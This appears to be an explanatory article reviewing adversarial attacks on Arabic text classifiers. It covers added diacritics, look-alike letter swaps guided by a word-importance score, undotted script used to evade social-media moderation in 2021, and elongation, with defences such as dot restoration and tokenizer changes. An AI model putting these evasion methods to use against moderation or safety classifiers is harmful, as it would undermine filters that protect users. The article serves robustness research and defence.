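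Having only two classes makes the task easier, which may explain part of the difference. Repeated tweets could explain more. Enlarging a small class usually means copying examples, and Alajmi and colleagues do not say whether they enlarged theirs before or after setting the test tweets aside. If they did it before, copies of the same tweet could have been in both the training and test sets. That would inflate the accuracy before the attack. It could also exaggerate the fall, because a model that relies on recognizing a repeated tweet may fail when the spelling changes.

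### The earlier spam study

The six attacks come from *Evaluating the adversarial robustness of Arabic spam classifiers* (Alajmi, Ahmad and Mohammed, 2024). According to Kuwait University's abstract for a seminar of the same name, the spam filter was 99.4% accurate on unaltered messages. The diacritics attack reduced accuracy by 95%, the most of the three character-level attacks. That leaves 4.4% if the fall is in percentage points, or about 5% if it is a share of the original accuracy. The two word-level attacks reduced accuracy by 23% on average, and paraphrasing reduced it by 77.4%. Two attacks that combined several kinds of change reduced accuracy to 8.3% and 0.9%.

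The spam study extends the finding to a second task, but it is not independent confirmation, because two of its three researchers also worked on the sentiment study and reused its attacks. The spam study's low score may also have a simpler cause than a search. The researchers may have altered only spam messages, since a spammer wants spam labeled as harmless. A filter that defaulted to "not spam" for unreadable messages would then be wrong nearly every time.

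### When the marks disappear

The tweets in the sentiment study had no diacritics, so removing diacritics would have changed nothing. Removal matters for a system that receives scripture, poetry or children's books, or one trained on text with vowel marks.

Aldarmaki and Ghannam (2023), in *Diacritic Recognition Performance in Arabic ASR*, describe two opposite effects of leaving out diacritics. It reduces sparsity, which occurs when one word has many spellings and the model sees each only a few times. But it also increases ambiguity, as with من, which has several readings.

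Both effects appear in a translation experiment by Fadel, Tuffaha and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Arabic Text Diacritization*. They trained Arabic-to-English systems on bare text, on text with diacritics, and on bare text with the diacritics as a separate input. Including diacritics in the text increased the number of distinct word pieces from about 32,000 to 186,000. Translation quality still improved by 0.31 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations, but it improved by 1.33 points when the diacritics were a separate input. The diacritics contained useful information, and the system used it better when they did not multiply the spellings of each word.

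The best evidence for large language models comes from Inoue and colleagues, who tested nine of them on 18,459 multiple-choice questions from three Arabic benchmarks. They prepared three versions of each question: the original, one without diacritics, and one in which a program had added diacritics to nearly every word. Averaged over the models and benchmarks, accuracy was 62.8% on the originals, 62.7% without diacritics and 56.2% with the added diacritics. Removing diacritics made a statistically significant difference in only five of the 27 combinations of model and benchmark, with four losses and one gain, none larger than 0.4 percentage points.

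Most of the questions had no diacritics, so deletion left them unchanged. The 3,120 questions with at least one mark are a fairer test. On those, average accuracy was 67.4% with the original marks, 67.0% with none and 59.2% with full marking. Keeping the original marks rather than removing them helped slightly, if at all.

Inoue and colleagues conclude that the models can handle the few diacritics in ordinary text but perform poorly when every word has them. Their largest benchmark, a set of school exam questions called ArabicMMLU, complicates that conclusion. Only 16.9% of its questions contain a diacritic, but 19.0% of all its words do, averaging 3.1 marks each, so some questions must include long passages with most of the vowels marked. On the questions with diacritics, the models averaged 65.5% with the original marks, 65.2% with the marks removed, and 55.5% once the program had marked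 everything.

The number of marks may therefore be only part of the problem. The program gets about one word in nine wrong, and it marked questions and answer options that people would normally leave unmarked. Models may also have seen some of the vowelled passages during training, particularly if they come from scripture. But a few long passages could account for most of the marked words, and the typical question in this group may have had only one or two marked words.

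Splitting words into more tokens does not fully explain the losses either, and how well a model handles the extra tokens seems to matter more than how many there are. In a separate sample of text, full marking raised the average number of tokens per word from 1.9 to 9.3 for Jais Chat, an Arabic-centred model, and from 1.9 to 10.1 for the newer Jais 2. But Jais Chat lost 12.5 points on the benchmarks, while Jais 2 lost only 6.0. Llama 3.1 went from 2.6 to 5.8 tokens per word and lost 12.4 points, while the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 2.4 to 6.3 and lost 0.7.

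None of these models' performance fell nearly as far as AraBERT's. The comparison is loose, however, because answering exam questions is a different task and nobody searched for the diacritics most likely to mislead each model.

Gorman and Pinter oppose routine deletion. They argue that a language model cannot learn to use diacritics that are absent from its training text, and that removing them creates avoidable ambiguity. Much of their evidence comes from other languages. GreekBERT, for example, was trained on text without accents and is poor at analysing word forms, and software that analyses Hebrew grammar often makes mistakes on speech transcripts that lack vowel marks. For Arabic tweets, deletion probably does almost no harm because they rarely contain diacritics. It could do more harm to a classifier of poetry or religious writing, where the marks are common and sometimes determine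 which word the writer meant, but none of these experiments tested one.

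## What happens when letters are swapped for look-alikes?

Replacing letters with look-alikes can do as much damage as adding diacritics and is harder to reverse. In 2021 Alshemali and Kalita changed one or two letters in a single word of each book review, and the accuracy of two classifiers fell by 21 to 30 percentage points. Alajmi and colleagues swapped letters throughout tweets, and AraBERT's accuracy fell from 94% to 0%.

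### Finding the word that matters most

Alshemali and Kalita presented their method as the first character-level attack on Arabic classifiers. It is a black-box attack, but it needs the classifier's probability for the correct label, so it would not work unchanged against a service that returns only the label.

The attack begins by spoiling each word in turn and measuring how far that probability falls. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced the formula, which they call the Replace-1 score:

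R1S(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, xᵢ′, …, xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the words of the text, F is the probability of the correct label, and xᵢ′ is the spoiled form of word i. Gao and colleagues used the unknown token as the spoiled form. Alshemali and Kalita inserted, deleted or replaced a random letter to make a string outside the classifier's dictionary. The attack in *TextBugger* (2018) deletes the word.

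The invented classifier that adds up word scores gave "a beautiful novel" a 0.89 probability of being positive. If "beautiful" becomes unknown, the probability drops to 0.45, so the word's R1S is 0.44. If "novel" becomes unknown instead, the probability drops only to 0.85, so the attack would target "beautiful".

### Finding the letter

Alshemali and Kalita drew up thirteen groups of letters. After a word is selected, the attack tries replacing each of its letters with the others in the same group.

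| How the letters differ | Groups |
|---|---|
| By their dots, sometimes only at the start or in the middle of a word | ب ت ث ن ي; ج ح خ; د ذ; ر ز; س ش; ص ض; ط ظ; ع غ; ف ق |
| By the shape of the stroke | ك ل |
| By dots or a hamza, in forms that writers often mix up | ه ة; و ؤ; ي ى ئ |

They based the groups on spelling mistakes by non-native learners of Arabic, but at least one of the studies they cite is weak support for that. Yassin, Share and Shalhoub-Awwad (2020), in *Learning to Spell in Arabic*, studied 96 native-speaking schoolchildren in northern Israel, who wrote stories from a series of pictures. Over a quarter of the children's spelling mistakes related to the look of the script, and the most common of these were wrong joins between letters and badly formed letters, rather than confusion between letters that differ in their dots. The attack may still produce believable typos,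 but this study does not show that they are typical.

The program tries each possible swap in the text, recalculates the fall in probability, and keeps the swap with the largest fall. Alshemali and Kalita also discarded any swap that produced a real word, using two collections of Arabic text as their dictionaries.

Their example is a short review that means "An interesting book, one of the simplest possible writing styles, and beautiful spiritual meanings." The word with the highest score is ممتع (mumtiʿ, "interesting"). In the groups, ت has four look-alikes, ع has one and م has none, so there are five possible swaps: ممبع, ممثع, ممنع, مميع and ممتغ. The program selected مميع, in which the two dots have moved from above the letter to below it. This changed the classifier's rating from 3 (positive) to 1, the lowest of four, even though the review still contained the word for "beautiful". The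 Arabic review has ten words, so the attack needs at most 16 queries: one for the original, ten to score the words and five to test the swaps.

The example also shows a gap in the filter, because مميع is a real word. In PHCC's *المميعات والنظام الغذائي لدى كبار السن*, a leaflet on diet for older patients in Qatar, مميع الدم means "blood thinner". With a different unwritten vowel, the same letters can mean "watered down", which would be a criticism of a book. A reader would probably still guess "interesting" from the context. But the filter can only catch words that occur in its two text collections, so it may have missed other real words.

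A variant of the attack changes two letters in the chosen word. In one book review, it turned غريبة ("strange") into غزينة, which is not a word. The classifier's predicted rating rose from 1 to 4, the highest, although the reviewer also wrote that they had failed to finish the book.

### The results from 2021

Alshemali and Kalita attacked the word-level CNN and two-way LSTM (Bi-LSTM) using a random sample of 1,280 reviews from a collection of 156,507. The reviews averaged 60 words. The classifier designs date from 2014 and 2018, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers also tested BERT and XLNet, another pretrained language model, on sorting news articles into seven topics.

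| Classifier and task | Before | One letter in one word | Two letters in one word | One letter in each of five words | Two letters in each of five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM, book reviews | 80.00% | 54.53% | 50.00% | 48.44% | 44.61% |
| CNN, book reviews | 82.00% | 61.10% | 56.40% | 56.80% | 50.00% |
| BERT, news | 90.00% | 67.50% | 65.00% | Not reported | Not reported |
| XLNet, news | 92.11% | 75.00% | 72.50% | Not reported | Not reported |

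Changing one letter in one word made the Bi-LSTM mislabel about 32% of the reviews it had labelled correctly, assuming that no wrong answers became right.

The similarity of the letters probably had little to do with this, though it may keep a person from noticing the swap. Both classifiers treat all unknown words alike, so a look-alike swap should do the same damage as any other misspelling. The scoring step in effect already measured that damage. The review results therefore show how heavily the two classifiers relied on their most important word.

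Changing a second letter in the same word lowered accuracy by another 4.5 points for the Bi-LSTM and 4.7 for the CNN, even though the first change should already have made the word unknown. Perhaps some words had no usable single swap, either because their letters have no look-alikes or because every swap produced a real word. Some misspellings may also have had their own vectors in the dictionary, since the training reviews came from ordinary readers who make typos. In both cases, allowing two changes gives the attack more strings to choose from.

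Attacking five words instead of one reduced accuracy by only another 4 to 6 points. Reviews that depended on a single word had already flipped, and the rest probably expressed the opinion in several places. Scoring words one at a time also works poorly on such reviews. If "interesting" and "beautiful" are each enough to make a review positive, altering either one alone changes little, so both get low scores and the attack may target less useful words instead.

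A character-level classifier can also fail, even though it has no word list that a misspelling could fall outside. Across eight datasets, Gao and colleagues' attack, which misspells the highest-scoring words, reduced accuracy by an average of 68% for a word-level LSTM and 48% for a character-level CNN.

### How far to trust the news results

The articles averaged 275 words, and the attack apparently changed one word in each, yet BERT lost 22.5 points. This is surprising because an article about football usually contains many words related to sport, so a classifier should be able to do without one of them. Alshemali and Kalita do not identify the versions of BERT and XLNet they used, so it is hard to tell how the tokenizers split the altered words.

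The scores are also oddly round, with five of the six being exact multiples of 2.5 points. With 1,280 articles, only about one possible score in 32 is such a multiple, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers may have rounded the scores or used a much smaller sample. With 40 articles, for example, each one would be worth 2.5 points, and the difference between changing one letter and two would be a single article. The review results do not have this problem. An accuracy of 54.53%, for instance, matches 698 correct out of 1,280 reviews.

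Alshemali and Kalita checked all four classifiers with McNemar's test, which compares two sets of answers to the same questions. Let b be the number of texts that were right before the attack and wrong after it, and c the number that went from wrong to right. If the attack had no effect, b and c should be about equal. The test calculates

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The p-value was below 0.05 in every case.

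The Bi-LSTM labelled 1,024 reviews correctly before the one-letter attack and 698 after it, so b − c is 326. The test statistic is also 326 if no review went from wrong to right, and it would still be about 127 if all 256 reviews that were wrong at first had become right. The test rules out chance as the cause of the fall, but it can't show whether look-alikes do more harm than other misspellings. That would require a comparison with random misspellings of the same words.

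### Look-alikes in tweets

Alajmi and colleagues also tried look-alike swaps on their five tweet classifiers, again without ranking words or letters by importance.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in percentage points | Average change to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 0% | 94 | 31% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 17% | 78 | 38% |
| Multilingual BERT | 87% | 48% | 39 | 18% |
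| XLM-T | 94% | 73% | 21 | 43% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 86% | 13 | 45% |

The models rank in the same order as they did under the diacritics attack. Some differences between the two attacks are too small to mean much. For example, CAMeLBERT scored 15% with added diacritics and 17% with look-alikes, a difference of two or three tweets if the subset had 115.

AraBERT got every attacked tweet wrong, which again suggests that the program kept changing characters until the label flipped.

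A look-alike swap can also create a word with the opposite sentiment. Adding one dot to رحيم (raḥīm, "merciful") gives رجيم (rajīm, "accursed"). Alajmi and colleagues do not mention discarding swaps that produce real words, so their attack may have included some like this. In those cases, a changed prediction would have been reasonable for the new word.

The performance drops for AraBERT and CAMeLBERT show that a model can fail badly even without unknown tokens. A swapped-in letter is almost certainly in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer can still split the word into known pieces or find it as a different word. Yet the swaps did about as much damage as added diacritics. Avoiding unknown tokens, for example by adding diacritics to the vocabulary, would therefore not be enough to make a model robust.

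MARBERT lost 13 points, compared with 5 under the diacritics attack. This is consistent with a tokenizer that deletes diacritics but not dots. The result is hard to interpret because the average change was 45%. If the program really replaced almost half the characters, it is difficult to see how any model could still classify 86% of the tweets correctly from their spelling.

The figures for average change may be too high. Alajmi and colleagues' published formula counts replacing a letter as one edit, but they explain the high percentages by describing a swap as a deletion plus an insertion, which would be two edits. If their software counted two edits per swap, the true share of altered characters could be half the reported figures, ranging from 9% for multilingual BERT to 22.5% for MARBERT.

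### Why the two sets of results do not compare

AraBERT's 94-point fall doesn't show that it is more fragile than the older Bi-LSTM, which lost 25 points when one letter changed, because the attack on AraBERT altered far more of the text. A review of 60 words with four letters each has about 240 letters, so changing one alters 0.4% of the text. The later attack altered 9% of the tweets' text by the lowest estimate, more than twenty times that share. The 2021 attack made up for its smaller scale by targeting the most damaging word.

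The tasks also differed. Tweets are short and had only two possible labels, while the reviews had four possible ratings. A change from 3 to 4 presumably counted as an error even though both are positive, which would make it easier to cause an error on a review. But a long review also contains more evidence that an attack on one word leaves untouched.

A fair comparison would run the same attack on both generations of models, with the same texts and the same number of permitted swaps. Alshemali and Kalita did not release their code, so other researchers would have to rebuild the attack from the description and settle some details themselves, such as whether the two-letter version tests every pair of swaps or combines the two best single ones.

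### Why a swap is hard to undo

Yassin and colleagues point out that a consonantal dot, unlike a diacritic, is part of its letter, much like the dot on an English i. A look-alike swap leaves an ordinary letter in the text, with nothing to mark it as altered. A program has no simple rule for deciding that the ي in مميع used to be ت.

The only fixed rule that would cancel every swap is to merge all the letters in each group. Suppose a clean-up step c replaced ب, ت, ث, ن and ي with one character. Then مميع and ممتع would become identical, c(x′) would equal c(x), and the swap could not change the label. But merging the first ten groups would reduce the alphabet from 28 letters to 14, and the number of possible four-letter strings would fall by a factor of 16, from 614,656 to 38,416. Many pairs of different words would become identical, such as the words for "poetry" and "price", much as they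 do when all the dots are removed from a text.

A few swaps are easier to reverse. Many Arabic systems already merge ة with ه and ى with ي, and accent stripping turns ؤ into و and ئ into ي. These steps cover the last three groups, whose letters are often interchangeable in everyday writing. An attacker who knows about them can avoid those groups and swap the dotted letters instead.

For the remaining groups, a program has to guess the intended word. The filter in the 2021 attack makes this easier because it discards most real words and leaves misspellings that a spelling checker can look for. Checking an ordinary dictionary would flag ممبع, one of the five swaps for ممتع ("interesting"), and trying the look-alikes of each letter would recover the original word. An attacker who keeps real words would be much harder to catch. If رحيم becomes رجيم, both spellings are correct, and only the rest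 of the sentence can show which one the writer meant.

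## Can a classifier read Arabic written without dots?

A classifier trained on ordinary Arabic does badly on undotted text, but fairly simple changes to its tokenizer recover most of the lost performance. On most tasks, small models trained on undotted text from the start do about as well as models trained on dotted text. Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratory tests, although writing without dots became known through social media.

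### The revival of 2021

Alhathloul and Ahmad (2022) explain in *Automatic dottization of Arabic text (Rasms) using deep recurrent neural networks* that Arabic writers first used bare letter shapes, then added dots, and later added diacritics.

Undotted writing came back in May 2021, during the fighting between Israel and Hamas, when many Arabic-speaking users complained that Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were removing posts in support of Palestinians. Al-Monitor's *How Egyptians are using an ancient Arabic script to evade censors* (2021) describes users who reported bans of 24 or 48 hours. Fady Ramzy, who lectures on digital media at the American University in Cairo, told the outlet that the platforms' algorithms were flagging certain words and hashtags. To avoid detection, people wrote in the early undotted script, put spaces between the letters of a word, or separated the letters with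 foreign symbols. Websites could convert a text automatically. The National adds that some users moved dots around or mixed in English letters. According to the language blog Arabic for Nerds, the platforms blamed the removals on a technical failure.

Users believed that leaving out the dots worked, but none of these reports measures how often it did. Middle East Eye's *Facebook users deploy old Arabic font to bypass algorithm, support Palestinians* comes closest to a test. It describes a widely shared undotted Facebook post that began "Death to Israel" and taunted the company's founder about his algorithms. The post was still online when the article came out, but it was a picture, so a text classifier could have processed the words only if Facebook had first extracted them from the image. The article also doesn't mention a dotted copy for comparison, so it doesn't show whether Facebook would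 have removed the same message in normal spelling.

The Jordan Times reports that some activists found the method effective. One woman in the article had also cut down on hashtags and stopped reposting pictures of blood or dead bodies, and either change could have kept her posts online. The National prints an example of disguised Arabic that Facebook mistranslated, but Facebook's translation software may have little in common with its moderation system.

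The effect of removing dots also depends on the word. Middle East Eye lists "Palestine", "resistance", "Israel", "Hamas" and "al-Aqsa" among the words that users thought led to restrictions. Without its dots, فلسطين ("Palestine") becomes ڡلسطٮں, and a filter that searches for the exact original string will miss it. But حماس ("Hamas") has no dotted letters, so the same kind of filter will still find it.

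### Which letters become the same?

*Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness* (Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani, 2026) reduces 29 characters (the 28 letters and a separate hamza) to 19 shapes. Seven have no dots and share their shape with no other letter, so they don't change. The table shows what happens to the rest.

| Letters before | Replacement | Is the replacement an ordinary Arabic letter? |
|---|---|---|
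| ج ح خ | ح | Yes |
| د ذ | د | Yes |
| ر ز | ر | Yes |
| س ش | س | Yes |
| ص ض | ص | Yes |
| ط ظ | ط | Yes |
| ع غ | ع | Yes |
| ي | ى | Yes |
| ب ت ث | ٮ | No |
| ف | ڡ | No |
| ق | ٯ | No |
| ن | ں | No |

The last four rows cover six letters, including the very common ن. Their replacements probably harm an unadapted classifier the most, because they can produce unknown tokens.

Researchers don't all use the same conversion. Alhathloul and Ahmad count 17 shapes for the 28 letters. Some letters look alike only at the start or in the middle of a word, so يكتب ("he writes"), تكتب ("she writes") and نكتب ("we write") look identical without their dots. A program that applied the table above regardless of position would give the three words different first characters, giving a classifier information that a reader doesn't have. Rom and Bar's conversion seems to follow the visible shape, since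 it makes "carpenter" and "seas" identical.

### How far the scores fell

Rom and Bar fine-tuned CAMeLBERT-Mix on dotted text for sentiment analysis and named-entity recognition, which marks the names of people, places and organisations. They then removed the dots from the test texts.

Sentiment F1 fell 25.69 points, from 70.55 to 44.86, and entity F1 fell 72.23 points, from 81.39 to 9.16. If every name the model marked had been correct, an F1 of 9.16 would mean it found about 5% of the names.

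Removing the dots probably hurt entity recognition more because that task requires a label for each word. A sentiment classifier gives one label to a whole text, so a few words that are still recognisable without dots can be enough to show the writer's opinion. An entity model has to decide whether a particular word is a name. If that word has become the unknown token, the model has only the neighbouring words to use, and many of those will have become unknown tokens too.

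The way researchers calculate the two scores also widens the gap. Suppose 40% of the texts in a sentiment test are negative and a classifier labels every text negative. Its F1 is 57 on the negative class and 0 on the positive class, so it averages about 29 despite having learned nothing. An entity model that marks no names gets 0. The sentiment score of 44.86 is therefore closer to guessing than it looks.

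XLM-T might lose less than CAMeLBERT-Mix, because its SentencePiece tokenizer keeps the letters around a missing character.

### Three ways to repair the damage

Rom and Bar tried three repairs, none of which required any further training of CAMeLBERT-Mix itself.

**Removing dots from the vocabulary.** This method removes the dots from the spelling of the tokenizer's 30,000 entries, while each entry keeps its ID and vector. If جميلة ("beautiful") is an entry, its spelling becomes حمٮله, and the undotted word leads to the vector that the network learned for "beautiful". However, 5,852 entries, about 20% of the vocabulary, become identical to others. A string can lead to only one ID, so if خميلة ("thicket") is also an entry, one of the two words will get the other's ID and vector. The tokenizer also no longer works properly on dotted text unless a program removes the dots first.

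**Adding undotted spellings.** Rom and Bar keep the original entries and add 17,280 undotted spellings, each mapped to the ID of a dotted entry. The number is well below 30,000, presumably because many entries have no dots to remove or share an undotted spelling with another entry. The tokenizer can then process both dotted and undotted text, but it still cannot resolve ambiguity. Without its dots, "poetry" is spelled like "price", an ordinary word that probably has its own entry, so the network is likely to receive "price" instead.

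**Restoring the dots.** Rom and Bar trained a translation model on 10 million tweets to turn undotted Arabic into dotted Arabic. The training data is easy to make, because removing the dots from any tweet gives an input whose correct output is the original tweet. The classifier and its tokenizer stay unchanged. Unlike a vocabulary lookup, the translation model can use the rest of the sentence to choose between "poetry" and "price", which look the same without dots.

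The share of the loss that a repair recovers is

(score after repair − undotted score) ÷ (dotted score − undotted score)

For example, removing the dots from the vocabulary gives a sentiment score of 64.50, so the share is (64.50 − 44.86) ÷ 25.69, or 76%.

| Test text and repair | Sentiment F1 | Share of loss recovered | Entity F1 | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dotted text | 70.55 | – | 81.39 | – |
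| Undotted text, no repair | 44.86 | 0% | 9.16 | 0% |
| Dots removed from the vocabulary | 64.50 | 76% | 72.85 | 88% |
| Undotted spellings added | 65.03 | 79% | 71.68 | 87% |
| Dots restored in the text | 68.27 | 91% | 67.97 | 81% |

Most of the original loss therefore came from the tokenizer rather than from ambiguity in the text. The two vocabulary repairs only reconnect undotted strings with vectors the network already had. They recover at least three quarters of the loss on both tasks without adding knowledge of Arabic or resolving ambiguous words.

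Restoring the dots works best for sentiment, where the score is 2.3 points lower than on the original dotted text, and worst for entities, where the gap is 13.4 points. Opinions often depend on common words, which will have appeared many times in the translation model's 10 million tweets. Names are rarer, and a wrong dot can turn a name into an ordinary word before the entity model receives it. The names in the entity test may also differ from those that people mention on Twitter. Counting the names restored with wrong dots would show how much of the gap comes from restoration errors.

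One of the two vocabulary repairs scores 0.5 points higher on sentiment and the other scores 1.2 points higher on entities, differences too small to choose between them on accuracy. Adding spellings is more convenient for a platform because most of its posts are written with dots.

A platform could also look for undotted posts and repair only those. Characters such as ٮ are so rare in modern Arabic that a simple search for them would find most undotted posts. It would miss a short post if removing the dots left only ordinary letters, as when the word for "poetry" becomes the word for "price". It would also miss posts whose writers had moved the dots instead of removing them.

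### How accurately can software restore the dots?

To their knowledge, Alhathloul and Ahmad wrote the first study of automatic dot restoration, and they name social media moderation as one use for it. One undotted sequence in their paper can stand for six words, and another for five. Other sequences fit only one Arabic word, so a program can restore their dots without context.

Restoring dots resembles adding diacritics. It is harder in one respect, because the vowels of an Arabic verb follow a limited number of patterns, which narrows the choice of marks, while dots follow no such pattern. But it is easier in that the program doesn't have to distinguish words that differ only in their vowels. The word ذهب, for example, can mean "gold" or "he went", depending on its last vowel, but the dots are the same in both cases.

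Alhathloul and Ahmad trained recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, on four collections of Arabic text, using either whole words or characters as units. The character version did better overall, and a further correction step improved results slightly.

Alomari and colleagues report that a similar character-level network got 1.25% of characters and 5.1% of words wrong on Arabic Wikipedia. If word errors were independent, a 20-word text would have a 65% chance of containing at least one wrong word. Real errors probably cluster in difficult passages, which would lower that figure. But tweets in dialect are likely to be harder than Wikipedia, which is written in edited standard Arabic.

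Such errors can lower translation quality, as an experiment in the same study shows. Alomari and colleagues trained one system to translate English into undotted Arabic, then restored the dots in its output, which scored 15.72 on the 100-point BLEU scale. A system that produced dotted Arabic directly scored 17.53. The errors may affect a classifier less, since a wrong dot matters only if it changes the label.

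### Training on undotted text from the start

Another approach is to train a model on undotted text, so that it never learns to depend on dots. Al-Shaibani and Ahmad tested this in *Dotless Arabic text for natural language processing* (2025). According to Alomari and colleagues, who built on this work, Al-Shaibani and Ahmad found that undotted text reduced vocabulary size and preserved performance.

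Alomari and colleagues trained separate models on dotted and undotted text and tested each on the same kind of text. They first deleted diacritics and tatweels and merged the alternative letter forms. The models in the table took whole words as input, except the one that identified the metre of classical poems, which took characters.

| Task | Measure | Dotted | Undotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of book reviews | Accuracy | 75.9% | 76.0% |
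| Topic of news articles | Accuracy | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | F1 | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Parts of speech | Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| Metre of poems | F1 | 91.9 | 86.4 |
| Arabic-to-English translation | BLEU | 26.40 | 25.55 |

The sentiment test had 2,338 reviews, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, and the difference of 0.1 could easily be chance. When Farasa separated prefixes and suffixes first, the dotted version was ahead by 0.6 points, which is also within the range of chance. Removing the dots reduced accuracy most clearly on poetic metre, which depends on the pattern of sounds in a line, because merging letters removes some information about those sounds.

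The entity result is the most useful one to compare with Rom and Bar's. Their model found almost no names once the dots were removed, but here a model trained without dots did slightly better than its dotted counterpart. This suggests that the collapse came mainly from the mismatch between training and test text. However, the dotted model here had an F1 of only 54.3, while CAMeLBERT-Mix reached 81.39 in Rom and Bar's test. The two scores may not be directly comparable, but a stronger model might use more of the information in the dots and so lose more without them.

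Alomari and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the merged letters look alike. They generated thousands of random tables that merge the 29 characters into 19 groups regardless of shape, then picked four with extreme values of entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. With whole words as input, the sentiment models trained on these scrambled texts were 74.6% to 76.8% accurate, about the same as the models trained on dotted and undotted Arabic.

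A human reader could not understand the scrambled texts, but the models could still classify them because each letter always had the same replacement, in training and in testing, and most words remained distinct. The similarity between ب and ٮ helps people read undotted Arabic but doesn't help a network.

A model trained only on undotted text can still classify ordinary posts if a program removes their dots first. Removing the dots alone would not affect such a filter, but adding spaces or foreign symbols between the letters could.

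### Newer language models

Alomari and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and lacked the computing resources to test large pretrained models at scale. The evidence on those models is indirect.

Some relevant research concerns Judeo-Arabic, the Arabic that Jewish communities wrote in Hebrew letters, mainly in the Middle Ages. Hebrew has only 22 letters, so writers put a dot above seven of them to represent additional Arabic letters. In *A Tale of Two Scripts*, Moreno Gonzalez, Alhafni and Habash (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o convert a medieval book into Arabic script with and without these dots. GPT-4o scored 90.4% with the dots and 86.4% without them. On the words that had originally contained dots, its score fell from 93.4% to 72.1%.

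GPT-4o could therefore often work out a missing dot from context, but far from always. Arabic script with all its dots removed would be harder in one way, because far more letters are affected. Five of the seven Hebrew pairs correspond to Arabic letters that differ only in their dots, such as د and ذ, and the test leaves most other Arabic distinctions intact. The score may also overstate GPT-4o's ability, since the book and its Arabic edition are both in an online library and could have been in its training data.

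Developers have begun to prepare training material for related problems. *Jais 3* (2026), which introduces an Arabic-centred language model, describes 12,619 candidate prompts with ambiguous misspellings, half of them in Arabic. The misspellings include errors in letter shapes and dots. The developers left these prompts out of the final round of fine-tuning and used a different set of altered questions instead. Even if the prompts had been included, they would have trained the model on requests with occasional wrong or missing dots, which are a much milder problem than a text with no dots at all.

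## What do elongation, alternative letter forms and dialect spellings do?

Many people stretch words, leave out a hamza or spell by ear without meaning to fool a classifier. In the few experiments on these habits, they mostly reduced sentiment classifiers' accuracy less than added diacritics or look-alike letters did. The largest drop was 31 percentage points, for CAMeLBERT on tweets that researchers had respelled by sound. Classifiers that identify a writer's dialect were much easier to disrupt than sentiment classifiers.

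### Stretched words

Writers can stretch a word with the tatweel, which has no meaning, or by repeating a letter, which usually adds emphasis. Alshahrani and Aksoy (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Multitask Learning for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection in Arabic*, give an example of repetition, راااائع for رائع ("wonderful").

No published experiment seems to have measured the effect of the tatweel alone. Alajmi and colleagues did not include it in the six attacks they tried on tweets, and Alshahrani and Aksoy did not include it in their attacks on a hate-speech detector. The best guide to its effect is how each model's tokenizer handles the character.

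Elongation probably hurts CAMeLBERT the most, because a single elongation stroke is likely to turn a whole word into the unknown token. Diacritics are likely to have the same effect, and they lowered CAMeLBERT's score by 80 points. XLM-T's score should fall less, since its SentencePiece tokenizer keeps the letters around an unknown character.

MARBERT would be the most informative model to test on stretched words. Its tokenizer appears to delete diacritics, so it is hard to tell whether the network itself can handle them. Accent stripping does not remove the tatweel, though, and the tweets in MARBERT's training data kept theirs. If MARBERT did well on stretched words, a likely reason would be that it was trained on them.

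An attacker can also stretch one word in many ways. The word جميلة ("beautiful") has four joins, and with 0 to 20 elongation strokes at each, it can be written in 21⁴, or 194,481, ways. A list of blocked words could not practically include them all, but a rule that deletes the elongation character would reduce them to one.

Repeated letters are less likely to produce unknown tokens, because the vocabulary almost certainly contains the individual letters. Instead, the tokenizer will usually split the stretched word into unfamiliar pieces. Those pieces may still help a sentiment classifier, since people tend to stretch words when they feel strongly. MARBERT's developers left repeated letters in its training tweets, so the model could have learned this association. Alshahrani and Aksoy removed both kinds of stretching before their detector processed a post, and they did not report its performance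 without this step.

A changed label is also harder to interpret when stretching a word adds emphasis. On a four-point scale, a review that calls a book "wonderful" might deserve a 3 and one that calls it "wooonderful" a 4. A classifier that raises its rating for the second review may be right, but it would be wrong to raise it because someone inserted a tatweel for layout.

### Alternative letter forms

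Missing hamzas and the use of ه for ة are among the most common spelling errors in *ArabiGEE* (2026), a classification of explanations for mistakes in Arabic writing. Its annotated examples include 47 nouns missing their hamza, such as الانسان for الإنسان ("the human being"), and 38 particles missing theirs, such as ان for أن ("that"). Another 40 words end in ه instead of ة, such as المدرسه for المدرسة ("the school").

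The most direct test of these changes is in *Aladdin Genies*, an undated set of slides by Alshahrani and Alshahrani from unpublished course work at Clarkson University. They applied fixed rules to texts and checked whether the output of existing classifiers changed. One rule replaced ة with ه, another replaced the hamza forms of alif with plain ا, and two more deleted diacritics and punctuation. These are all common clean-up rules, so the experiment also shows what can happen when someone cleans a text in a way that the classifier's training did not include.

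Three of the classifiers identified dialects and three identified sentiment. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Task and model | ة to ه | Alif forms to ا | Diacritics deleted | Punctuation deleted | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect, MARBERT | 47.6% | 0% | 0% | 7.6% | 52.0% |
| Dialect, CAMeLBERT-Mix | 64.8% | 60.8% | 30.0% | 13.6% | 85.2% |
| Dialect, CAMeLBERT trained on standard Arabic | 42.8% | 28.0% | 29.6% | 46.0% | 60.4% |
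| Sentiment, MARBERT | 6.4% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| Sentiment, CAMeLBERT trained on dialect | 6.0% | 7.6% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 18.8% |
| Sentiment, CAMeLBERT-Mix | 6.0% | 5.6% | 8.8% | 5.6% | 14.8% |

The sentiment classifiers were fairly robust. Changing ة to ه changed about as many of their predictions as deleting the punctuation did. With 250 texts per test, 6.4% is 16 texts and 5.6% is 14, so the difference means little.

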